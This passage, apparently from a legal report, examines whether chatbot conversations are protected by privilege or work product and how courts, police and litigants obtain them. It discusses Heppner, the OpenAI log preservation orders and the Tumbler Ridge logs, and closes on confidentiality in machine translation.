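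*Tate Group v. Legacy*, from the Texas Business Court, conflicts with *Heppner* more directly, because the party that used ChatGPT had lawyers. The user was a company representative who was not a lawyer, but this did not matter because Texas protects material prepared "by or for a party". Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately, protected most of them, and ordered the company to hand over some pages that were not work product.

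Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between *Heppner* and the civil cases more to their circumstances than to a disagreement between courts. The law firm Foley calls *Tate* an express rejection of Judge Rakoff's reasoning in *Heppner*, which seems more accurate for that case. Although the two judges applied different rules, Judge Dorfman, who decided *Tate*, said that he disagreed with *Heppner*. His ruling was a brief minute entry, so it gives later courts little reasoning to build on.

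| Case and court (2026) | User | Tool | Protection claimed | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court, Michigan, 10 February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | ChatGPT | Privilege and work product | Work product; using a tool does not disclose material to an adversary |
| *United States v. Heppner*, federal court, New York, 17 February | Criminal defendant, acting without his lawyers' direction | Claude | Privilege and work product | Neither; Claude is not a lawyer, its provider could disclose the data, and counsel did not direct the work |
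| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court, Colorado, 30 March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Not yet disclosed | Work product | Work product, but the plaintiff had to name the tool he used with confidential documents |
| *Tym v. Cerno*, US trial court | Plaintiff preparing his own filings | Not specified | Work product | Work product if he used AI; followed *Morgan* for this case only |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, 3 June | Representative of a company with lawyers | ChatGPT | Work product | Work product for most pages; Texas protects a party's own preparation |
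| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state trial court, 4 June | Defendant without a lawyer | ChatGPT | Work product | Work product; the judge quashed the subpoena to OpenAI |

The difference between the two protections does not resolve every disagreement. If a chatbot is a tool and not a person, as Patti wrote, then a client who types into it has arguably told no one, and it is hard to see why she should lose her privilege. Fischer and Dominguez Braswell thought users could reasonably expect some confidentiality, while Rakoff thought Heppner could expect none. The civil judges didn't have to apply their view to privilege, because work-product protection was enough to decide their cases. A court will have to do so when a client in a civil case claims privilege over something her lawyer told her that she then typed into a chatbot.

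### Should the terms of service decide?

Curl and Kshirsagar think Heppner deserved to lose. If he had searched Google for ways to defend a securities fraud charge and given his lawyers the results, the searches would not have been privileged. A conversation with a knowledgeable friend who was not a lawyer would not have been privileged either. But they argue that Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Heppner was not communicating with a lawyer, and should not have made confidentiality depend on Anthropic's privacy policy.

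Their main worry is that many other services have similar terms. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 do, so Rakoff's reasoning could threaten the privilege for a letter that a client drafts to her lawyer in an online document. Steptoe raises the same objection using email, since courts routinely accept privilege claims over messages on outside companies' servers.

Courts have also previously declined to treat such policies as decisive. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee kept her privilege when she used personal email on a work computer, despite her employer's monitoring policy. In 2024 the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Rakoff, held that Google's terms did not end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy from the government in his emails. That ruling concerned searches, but it makes a privacy policy harder to treat as conclusive.

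Curl and Kshirsagar would ask instead whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. They worry about clients who can't afford human translators or other helpers, such as forensic accountants, who charge $300 to $500 an hour.

Curl and Kshirsagar's advice to stop after the first requirement would not have resolved the issue in the footnote. If Heppner's documents repeated what his lawyers had told him, that information was originally privileged, even though his conversation with Claude was not. A court would still have to decide whether he waived the privilege by typing the information into a chatbot. Under their own test, Heppner might have kept those passages private, but not the rest.

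The most detailed defence of *Heppner* is in an article published by the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association in response to Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, the founder of a company that makes AI for courts. McCormack and Klapper argue that disclosure to an outsider should waive privilege only when the outsider could testify, be forced to produce the information, or choose to reveal it. They say Claude can't truly receive a confidence or choose to reveal one.

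The article replies that a chatbot may reveal information without choosing to. If the provider trains a later model on a user's conversation, that model might reproduce a distinctive passage from it for someone else. Researchers have extracted memorised text from several commercial models, including long passages of books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might also repeat them when asked, much as a witness could. Ordinary cloud storage does not carry these risks.

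The risk from training is real, but it fits Heppner's case poorly. Rakoff cited a February 2025 version of the policy, and Mireshghallah and Li found that Anthropic did not begin training on consumer chats by default until that September. The opinion does not establish when in 2025 Heppner wrote his prompts or what settings he used. Even according to the article, the risk may be very small.

The bar association's defence of the work-product ruling is stronger. More than twenty years earlier, the Second Circuit had limited the protection in criminal cases to material prepared by lawyers or at their request, and a trial judge can't overrule that decision. Critics who want a broader rule for criminal defendants need to persuade a higher court.

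The two sides draw opposite conclusions about confidentiality from the fact that a chatbot replies. The article treats this as a reason to see the chatbot as another person to whom the user has disclosed the information. For Dominguez Braswell, a machine that encourages intimacy gives its users more reason to expect privacy. Confidentiality depends on who can read the conversation afterwards, and neither argument establishes that. A court would learn more from the provider's actual practices, such as whether its staff can see the conversation and how long it stays on the server. This approach would distinguish a consumer account from one with zero data retention, though it would also favour people who can pay for better terms.

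### When the other side can see the prompts anyway

A litigant can lose work-product protection by using AI results as evidence. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the plaintiffs' lawyers had written prompts to test whether ChatGPT infringed copyright. The court treated the prompts as opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind, because they reflected the lawyers' thinking. The plaintiffs waived protection only for the prompts and outputs they had included in their complaint.

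Music publishers suing Anthropic had to disclose much more. Borden explains that the publishers planned to call witnesses to testify that their prompts were the kind "anyone could do" and had produced infringing lyrics. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), the court ordered the publishers to produce all the prompts and outputs their investigators and witnesses had used after the lawsuit began, including unsuccessful ones. Otherwise the publishers could have shown the judge a few striking results and hidden the many attempts that produced nothing. Their lawyers could still withhold prompts they had never given to a witness.

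Expert witnesses get less protection because the other side is entitled to test their methods. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the court ordered production of prompts that an expert had used to narrow thousands of documents to the ones she worked with. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that, in a case where nobody had kept a complete record of such prompts, a district judge has now held that they are part of the basis for an expert's opinions. An expert who uses a service with zero data retention therefore needs to save the prompts herself.

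A litigant also cannot claim privilege by using a chatbot as her lawyer. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a plaintiff without a lawyer kept ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyers questioned her under oath. When they asked whether she was feeding it their questions, she invoked attorney-client privilege. The court told her she had no such privilege without an attorney and barred her from using ChatGPT this way.

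### Protective orders

Litigants also hold other people's confidential information, because each side must give relevant documents to the other during discovery. A protective order limits what they may do with that information. Pasting an opponent's medical or financial records into a chatbot can violate such an order, even if the litigant's prompts are work product.

In *Morgan*, V2X wanted to know which AI tool Archie Morgan had used with its documents. He objected that the name would reveal his strategy. Dominguez Braswell saw no reason to think so, and ordered him to name the tool so that V2X could assess whether its confidential information was at risk. In *Tate*, Dorfman went further and ordered the company to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT.

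Dominguez Braswell also wrote a new clause for the protective order. Neither side may enter confidential information into an AI system unless a contract:

- forbids the provider to store inputs or use them for training,
- forbids it to disclose them to anyone else, except where the service can't work without doing so, and
- lets the user have the information deleted on request.

A party relying on such a contract has to keep written proof of its terms. Any outside company that needs the information to deliver the service has to accept equally strict obligations.

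She acknowledged that this ruled out most free and cheap AI tools, including the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. V2X's lawyers could buy a business service that met the conditions, but Morgan probably could not. She therefore warned both sides against labelling too many documents confidential. Morgan could still use AI for work that didn't involve those documents, such as legal research. But a discrimination case often depends on the employer's internal records, so the restriction may have kept him from using AI where it would have helped most.

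A federal court in Kansas imposed a wider restriction in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, barring the parties from putting any discovery material into open AI tools, even if it was not marked confidential (Smith, 2026, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*). The parties could still use closed tools. The court was concerned that nobody could retrieve documents once a provider had trained a model on them. It also thought that companies might hand over fewer documents, or black out more of them, if they expected their opponents to put them into open tools.

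These orders are mostly written for a person uploading a file, but AI agents can also open files on the user's computer. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided in Kansas on 2 December 2026, Alan Tillman was defending himself in a trademark case. He kept Airbnb's confidential documents in a folder on his hard drive and let Codex, OpenAI's software agent, work with that folder. He told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded." The protective order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before he submitted confidential material to an AI tool, and he had not done so.

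Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland rejected this defence, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. She found that giving the program access to the files was submitting them, and Tillman had admitted that the program had reviewed an expert's report. Her reading makes sense because an agent can send a file's contents to a model on the provider's servers while the file stays on a hard drive.

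Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move that material where his AI tools can't access it. He also has to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. Wieland refused to ban AI from the whole case or strike the filings Tillman had written with it. He can still ask a district judge to review the ruling.

Tillman would have had trouble complying even if he had understood the clause. He had to certify that he could delete all the confidential information from the AI tool. He told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder and saved outputs, but could not vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems. Few users could, though a contract with the provider might give them enough assurance to sign, and running a model entirely on their own computer would leave deletion largely under their control.

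### Therapy-like conversations, appeals and England

None of these cases involved someone who used a chatbot for emotional support. The psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee* covers licensed professionals, and Rakoff's insistence on a trusting human relationship would exclude a chatbot even if it gave good advice. Work-product protection would rarely help either, because few people seek emotional support to prepare for a lawsuit.

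*Warner* shows that work-product protection has little to do with how private the material is. Patti's order kept Warner's ChatGPT materials from the defendants but required her to authorise the release of records from two therapists and a doctor. Someone who told a chatbot about her marriage instead of her lawsuit would have a weaker claim to keep that conversation out of court than Warner had for her draft arguments.

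According to Borden, no federal appeals court had decided by 31 July 2026 whether privilege or work-product protection covers AI conversations. The rulings therefore bind few other courts, and a client can't safely assume a judge in another state will agree with any of them.

In England, the leading statement comes from *Munir* (2026), an immigration tribunal case about a solicitor's conduct. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that the solicitor admitted the uploads. Judge Fiona Lindsley of the Upper Tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". In her view, this breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege, and lawyers who do it should report themselves to their regulator. She considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot safe from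 these risks.

This goes further than *Heppner*, because Rakoff relied on what Anthropic might do with Heppner's data and did not suggest that Heppner had published it. It also describes the technology in a doubtful way. OpenAI may store an uploaded document and train on it, but the public can't look it up. The barrister Peter Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that what happens to the document should change how lawyers read *Munir*. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the decision as the first direct comment on the subject by an English court or tribunal, but notes that nobody had asked the tribunal to decide the privilege question. A later court could therefore disagree, though a solicitor who ignores the warning still risks a disciplinary investigation.

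## Who can obtain the records, and how?

FBI agents got Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude from a device they seized under a search warrant, so they didn't need Anthropic's help, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Rules Some AI Chats Are Not Protected by Legal Privilege* (2026). Investigators and litigants can also demand a conversation from the user or the provider. These are the main routes in the United States, and each has its own legal test.

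| Route | Who can use it | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing the user's device | Police and prosecutors | Usually a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe the device holds evidence of a crime |
| Discovery from the user | The other side in a lawsuit | The chats must be relevant, not privileged, and worth the burden of producing them |
| Civil subpoena to the provider | The other side in a lawsuit | Relevance without undue burden; if the Stored Communications Act applies, the provider can't release the text without the user's consent or another exception |
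| Search warrant to the provider | Police and prosecutors | Probable cause, and a specific description of the records |
| Emergency request | Police and other officials | The provider must believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury; it may refuse |
| Preservation | Officials, or a litigant with a court order | Under the Act, officials can make a provider save existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant; a civil court can order a party to save relevant evidence |

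### From the user

Police who can open a suspect's phone may find the chats there without needing to contact the provider. In a civil case, the opposing party can get the chats through discovery.

A teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a conversation in which he asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. R.K.C. later settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta, and a partner at his law firm said the messages had not affected the outcome. People who sue over psychological harm make their state of mind relevant, so the other side can often justify asking for their most intimate chats.

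The Washington Post reviewed public court records in August 2026 and found 12 cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot conversations. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), which summarises the review, notes that the real number is probably higher because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. It also describes a Florida case in which OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user, Darren Zhou. Police said his chats supported the credibility of threats he had sent to an ex-girlfriend, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026.

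### The Stored Communications Act

A litigant can also subpoena the provider, as the plaintiffs in *Assini* did with OpenAI. Whether the provider may comply depends largely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress passed to protect stored electronic messages that the Constitution might not protect (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

Section 2702 of the Act forbids companies that provide certain communication and computing services to the public from revealing the contents of users' messages to anyone. Cheon and colleagues list exceptions for consent, for emergencies involving danger of death or serious physical injury, and for messages that a provider came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A provider may also disclose messages to protect its own rights or property. If police are looking for a missing man who may be suicidal, for example, the emergency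 exception allows a provider to give them his recent messages but doesn't require it to.

Another part, section 2703, lets officials compel disclosure. They generally need a warrant for the text of messages, but a subpoena is enough for basic account details such as a name and payment method.

The Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so a divorce lawyer who asks an email company for a husband's messages will usually fail. Mondaq's *Stored Communications Act* advises litigants to ask the sender or recipient instead. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the same rule probably applies to ChatGPT.

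The Act covers a chatbot company only if the company provides one of two services. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, and a remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. Congress wrote these definitions in 1986, without chatbots in mind.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the law covers chatbots. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that passes between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though nobody is reading at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of those communications. A prompt is much like a search query, and she thinks the chatbot's reply counts too. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably fall into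 both categories.

The wording of section 2702 complicates this view. The section protects material held by a remote computing service only if the company stores it "solely" to provide storage or processing and has no authority to read it for other purposes. Consumer chatbot providers often reserve the right to use conversations for training. A court could decide that those terms take the provider outside this part of the Act, leaving users less protected because the provider reserved that right. The Act might still apply, though, because the company could also qualify as an electronic communication service.

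In December 2026, OpenAI told a federal judge in California that the Act was a reason to keep some ChatGPT logs secret. The judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She was deciding only whether to seal documents in one lawsuit, and she did not rule that the Act doesn't apply. Lawyers who want to subpoena a chatbot provider can still cite her finding.

If the Act does not cover chatbots, a husband's lawyer could try to get his wife's conversations from OpenAI without asking her. A provider could also give them to police voluntarily, even without an emergency, unless its own promises or other privacy laws prevented it.

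### Warrants and the third-party doctrine

Federal agents already seem to assume that they need a warrant. Pfefferkorn describes one that Homeland Security Investigations obtained under the Act to get records from OpenAI. The agents knew a prompt the user had entered and the response, but not who he was. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OpenAI's policy is to release users' content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders, but doesn't make clear which it requires for content.

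The Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts government searches, might require a warrant even if the Act does not. The main obstacle is the third-party doctrine. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, so police could get a customer's bank records, or a list of the phone numbers he had dialled, without a warrant. If courts applied this rule strictly to chatbots, the Fourth Amendment would not protect anything a user typed.

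In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to records showing where a man's mobile phone had been over 127 days. The records revealed a great deal about his life, and he had not really chosen to share them, because phones create them automatically and are hard to live without. The Court called its decision narrow and left in place its earlier rulings on bank records and dialled numbers.

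The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google supplied two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that the justices held, by six votes to three, that this was a search. Chatrie had switched on Google's location history himself, but Justice Kagan wrote that people do not surrender their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Alito dissented.

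*Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that chatbot users give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms. It doesn't settle the matter, because a phone records its location in the background, while a chatbot user writes each message. Email is a closer comparison, and a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that police need a warrant for the contents of emails, even though the email company can sometimes read them. A chatbot conversation about a user's health or marriage is at least as private as an email on the same subject.

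The Perkins Coie panel suggested that a court might find less expectation of privacy if a user used agents or plug-ins that sent the conversation to several companies. Pfefferkorn, writing before the *Chatrie* decision, expected years of litigation over how it would apply to AI.

She is most concerned about reverse warrants, with which police start from a piece of information and ask a company to find the people connected to it. Police could ask for everyone who had entered a particular question about poison, including novelists and worried parents. The warrant in the Homeland Security case covered only one account, but a company able to find that account could presumably find others. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, which are reverse warrants for location data, these grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored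 location data so that it could no longer answer them.

Government requests to OpenAI are still rare. According to TechSpot, the company's transparency data show that it disclosed information from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Pfefferkorn puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a tenth of the world's population, so the disclosures affected roughly one account in ten million. The count excludes chats that police found on phones or that litigants got from users.

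### The order to keep deleted chats

The largest demands for ChatGPT conversations have come from newspapers, which had no interest in any particular user. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The news organisations wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles and worried that evidence was disappearing as OpenAI deleted chats.

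In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May the company still hadn't said whether it would. Wang then ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

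The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and OpenAI API customers without zero data retention. Enterprise and education accounts were exempt, according to a notice from OpenAI that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. So the order mostly affected people who had not negotiated a contract with OpenAI.

One ChatGPT user tried to intervene, arguing that the order could create a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang rejected this, replying that "The judiciary is not a law enforcement agency", as *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* recounts. She treated users' privacy rights as a side issue in a copyright case. She was right that saving chats for a lawsuit is not surveillance, but the order left OpenAI with records it would otherwise have destroyed, and police might later seek them with a warrant.

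OpenAI also objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June, according to Belanger (2025) in *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. It still had to keep the chats it had already saved.

### Twenty million conversations

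The publishers and OpenAI were also arguing over older chats. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. That sample came from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business accounts and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

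OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over the relevant conversations, but the publishers asked for all of it. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after de-identifying it, and in December she refused to reconsider.

OpenAI (2025) argued in its objection that nearly all of these conversations were unrelated to the publishers' work. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were related, or about 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI proposed finding those with keywords and software that matches passages of text, and using automated classifiers to describe what people did in the other conversations without showing anyone the text.

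Wang considered the remaining conversations relevant too, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people use ChatGPT. If the company wanted to argue that most uses had nothing to do with news articles, the publishers had reason to check that claim. OpenAI's classifiers could have provided some of this evidence with much less intrusion, but the publishers would have had to trust how their opponent sorted the data.

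To protect the people who had written the chats, OpenAI de-identified the logs before producing them, removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. Its process was not designed to remove private facts that do not identify someone directly, such as medical details, immigration status or confidential source code. A lawyer could therefore still read about a user's miscarriage or debts, though perhaps without knowing who the user was.

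Enough such details can also reveal who someone is. OpenAI points out in its brief that AOL published search queries from 650,000 users in 2006 with the names removed, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. The ChatGPT logs were safer than AOL's because a protective order kept them from outsiders. But ChatGPT users had no opportunity to object and couldn't easily find out whether their chats were in the sample.

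Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) describes three safeguards that Wang had relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order. OpenAI had cited a ruling that protected innocent people's wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI (quoted by the law firm Pearl Cohen).

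Judge Stein was reviewing Wang's decision only for clear error or a mistake of law, so he didn't have to decide whether OpenAI's proposal would have been better. Six weeks later, Judge Rakoff quoted Stein's ruling in *Heppner* to support the view that AI users lack substantial privacy interests in their conversations. The circumstances were very different. Stein had approved the release of chats without names, under a protective order, while prosecutors wanted to use Heppner's chats against him.

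OpenAI's brief relied on the rules that limit discovery to what a case reasonably needs. It did not cite the Stored Communications Act, which OpenAI later invoked in California, so Stein did not decide on review whether the Act prevents a provider from handing over its users' chats when the provider is itself a party.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles. The two sides still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026).

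In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The accusations included deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company facing such claims has a reason to keep more of its users' conversations than it needs to run the service.

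### The Tumbler Ridge logs

Documents a company produces in discovery usually stay between the parties. Once someone files them with a court, the public can generally read them unless a judge seals them. The dispute over Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs was about this public access.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then shot herself. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California, partly because it banned her account in 2025 without alerting police. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the logs sealed, while the plaintiffs wanted them made public with some parts blacked out.

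District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December against OpenAI, which had asked for a blanket seal even though the media had already reported many of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the company needed specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access.

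OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police hadn't asked for a seal and the province opposed one. Corley also noted that no person or body from British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the logs. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for advice about making explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing that material. She refused the plaintiffs' request to black out sexual content, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor were central to the case.

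Corley's decision is easy to defend because Van Rootselaar was dead and the company arguing for secrecy was the one the plaintiffs accused of negligence. But it also shows a weakness in relying on providers to protect users' privacy. A provider may defend a user's privacy more firmly when the logs embarrass the provider, and a judge may reasonably trust its arguments less in those cases.

### Canada

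British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. The company is contesting the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner enforces privacy law and isn't a party to the California lawsuits, so this route doesn't require a criminal charge or a civil claim.

Canadian police can ask a judge for a production order, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence and that the records will provide evidence of it. Canada's Supreme Court has not adopted the third-party doctrine as a general rule. In *R. v. Jones* (2017), it held that a man could reasonably expect privacy in text messages stored by a phone company, although police had lawfully obtained them with a production order. The same reasoning would probably protect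 text stored by a chatbot provider. In practice, police may be able to get a Canadian user's chats about as easily as an American's, since they could do so in either country with a judge's approval, but the Canadian has less need to argue about whether she gave up her privacy by using the service.

### What deleting a chat achieves

Deleting a chat keeps it from anyone who later opens the user's account. The provider usually keeps a deleted chat for 30 days, after which a warrant will generally yield no identifiable copy. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample of 20 million chats did not include deleted or temporary ones.

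Deleting a conversation doesn't remove screenshots, exported files or copies the user has sent to a friend. A preservation request that arrives before the 30-day deletion period ends can also stop the provider from erasing its copy. From May to September 2025, OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT conversations that consumers deleted, even though those consumers could no longer see them.

A user who expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence, including chats that would hurt her case. If she deletes them so that the other side can't use them, a judge can tell jurors to assume that they were unfavourable to her. Deleting them to obstruct a criminal investigation can be a crime.

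## What should an AI translator be bound to?

Unlike someone who deletes a chatbot conversation, people who speak through a translation app may not realise that it creates a written record, because they only hear a voice in another language.

### From the microphone to the translation

Most speech translation has three stages. Suppose a patient says in Spanish, "I'm HIV positive, and my husband doesn't know." Her phone records her and usually sends the audio to a server, where a speech recognition model turns it into Spanish text. A second model translates the text into English, and a third converts the English into speech. Some newer systems translate speech directly into speech, but many still produce text to show on the screen.

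Her sentence can therefore exist as a recording of her voice, a Spanish transcript, an English translation and a recording in a synthetic voice. The service needs these copies for only a few seconds, but the app may save a history on the phone and copy it to the user's account. As with a chatbot, the provider and any other company whose model the app uses may also keep the text to train later models.

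Typed text doesn't include a person's voice, which could identify her even if she never gave her name. But people paste whole documents into translation websites, so a single typed request can reveal far more than a spoken sentence.

### The Translate.com exposure

On 3 September 2017 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that employees of the oil company Statoil had found text from Translate.com, a free translation website that used Microsoft's software, through ordinary Google searches. The exposed Statoil material included contracts, dismissal letters and plans to cut staff, according to Quartz, quoted in beSpacific's *Online translation applications may pose security risk*. The trade publication Slator estimated that Google had indexed millions of pages containing sensitive information.

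Translate.com stored users' texts on public pages so that volunteers could edit them to improve its machine translations. Google could index these pages, so no one had to hack the site to find the texts. The company told Quartz that it had stopped using volunteers in 2015 and no longer needed to store texts this way, but people could still find users' texts in 2017.

Quartz's *If you value your privacy, be careful with online translation tools* reports that Translate.com apologised but advised people to remove identifying details before using any free translator. The company said businesses with sensitive documents should have used its separate enterprise service. The Oslo Stock Exchange blocked its employees from using Translate.com and Google Translate.

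Translate.com made the texts public to get better translations. Many current rules also rely on human reviewers for accuracy, so it matters who those reviewers are and what happens to the text afterwards.

### Hospitals

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its language rules are in *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR). A hospital that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. A consent form for surgery would meet all three conditions.

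The review requirement concerns accuracy and does not limit where the software sends the text or how long the provider keeps it. Elsewhere, the regulation requires language services to protect the patient's privacy, and eCFR's *Definitions* requires qualified interpreters and translators to follow professional ethics, including client confidentiality. The person who reviews the translation therefore has a duty of confidentiality, but the software company does not have one under these provisions, though a HIPAA contract with the hospital can impose one.

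The regulation defines machine translation as text-based, sometimes with audio input or output. That definition doesn't fit a spoken consultation well, because nobody can review a sentence before the doctor hears it. When a conversation requires interpretation, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter. Software probably can't qualify, because the definition of a qualified interpreter includes following professional ethics. The patient may refuse the interpreter and use her own phone to translate instead.

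The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) allows an ambulance crew with no other language help to use machine translation in an emergency. A qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable, so someone has to keep the text until then. For low-risk text that nobody reviews, the letter tells hospitals to warn patients about possible errors but doesn't tell them to explain where the patient's words go.

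These rules survived recent litigation in which a federal court struck down gender-identity provisions of the 2024 regulation. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. In July, HHS (2026) announced the end of liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group (disparate impact) under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, but those rules are separate from the regulation on machine translation.

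### Courts, police and immigration services

Court guidance distinguishes more clearly between accuracy and confidentiality. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide for the National Center for State Courts, cites a 2021 study of Google's translations of hospital discharge instructions, in which accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. Current systems are probably better, but someone who reads only one of the two languages still can't tell whether the software translated a hearing date correctly. One court's pilot system repeatedly translated "court" as a sports court.

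Spulak recommends that courts never use machine translation in the courtroom. Staff could use it for brief exchanges elsewhere, such as giving directions to the bathroom or finding out what kind of help a person needs. Professional translators should review any translated form or legal information.

Spulak warns that free services may train on what users enter. Before staff use an app to talk with someone in person, Spulak advises, they should explain in that person's language how the app stores and uses data, and let them opt out. A court can keep more control by commissioning its own system. According to the State Justice Institute, the court in Orange County, California, customised a company's product for Spanish and Vietnamese and hired certified translators and interpreters to check the results.

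The guide also tells courts to plan how they will store inputs and outputs for audits and complaints. A woman who missed a hearing because the software gave her the wrong date would need that record, but it might also contain what she told the clerk about an abusive husband. The court could reduce the risk of disclosure by holding the record itself, keeping it from the app's provider, and deleting it once the time for complaints has passed.

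Courts may be using machine translation more than their managers realise. Only one of the eleven states that answered a survey cited by Spulak used it, and only for captions in English. Yet CRLA's *Language Access Advocates’ Comments* (2026) found that at least 32 California county courts had relied on it outside the courtroom at various times since about 2020, including at counters and clerks' windows.

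In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car. A federal judge excluded the drugs the trooper found because the translation was too unreliable to show that the driver had understood and consented. The decision was about the translation's accuracy, not the driver's privacy from Google.

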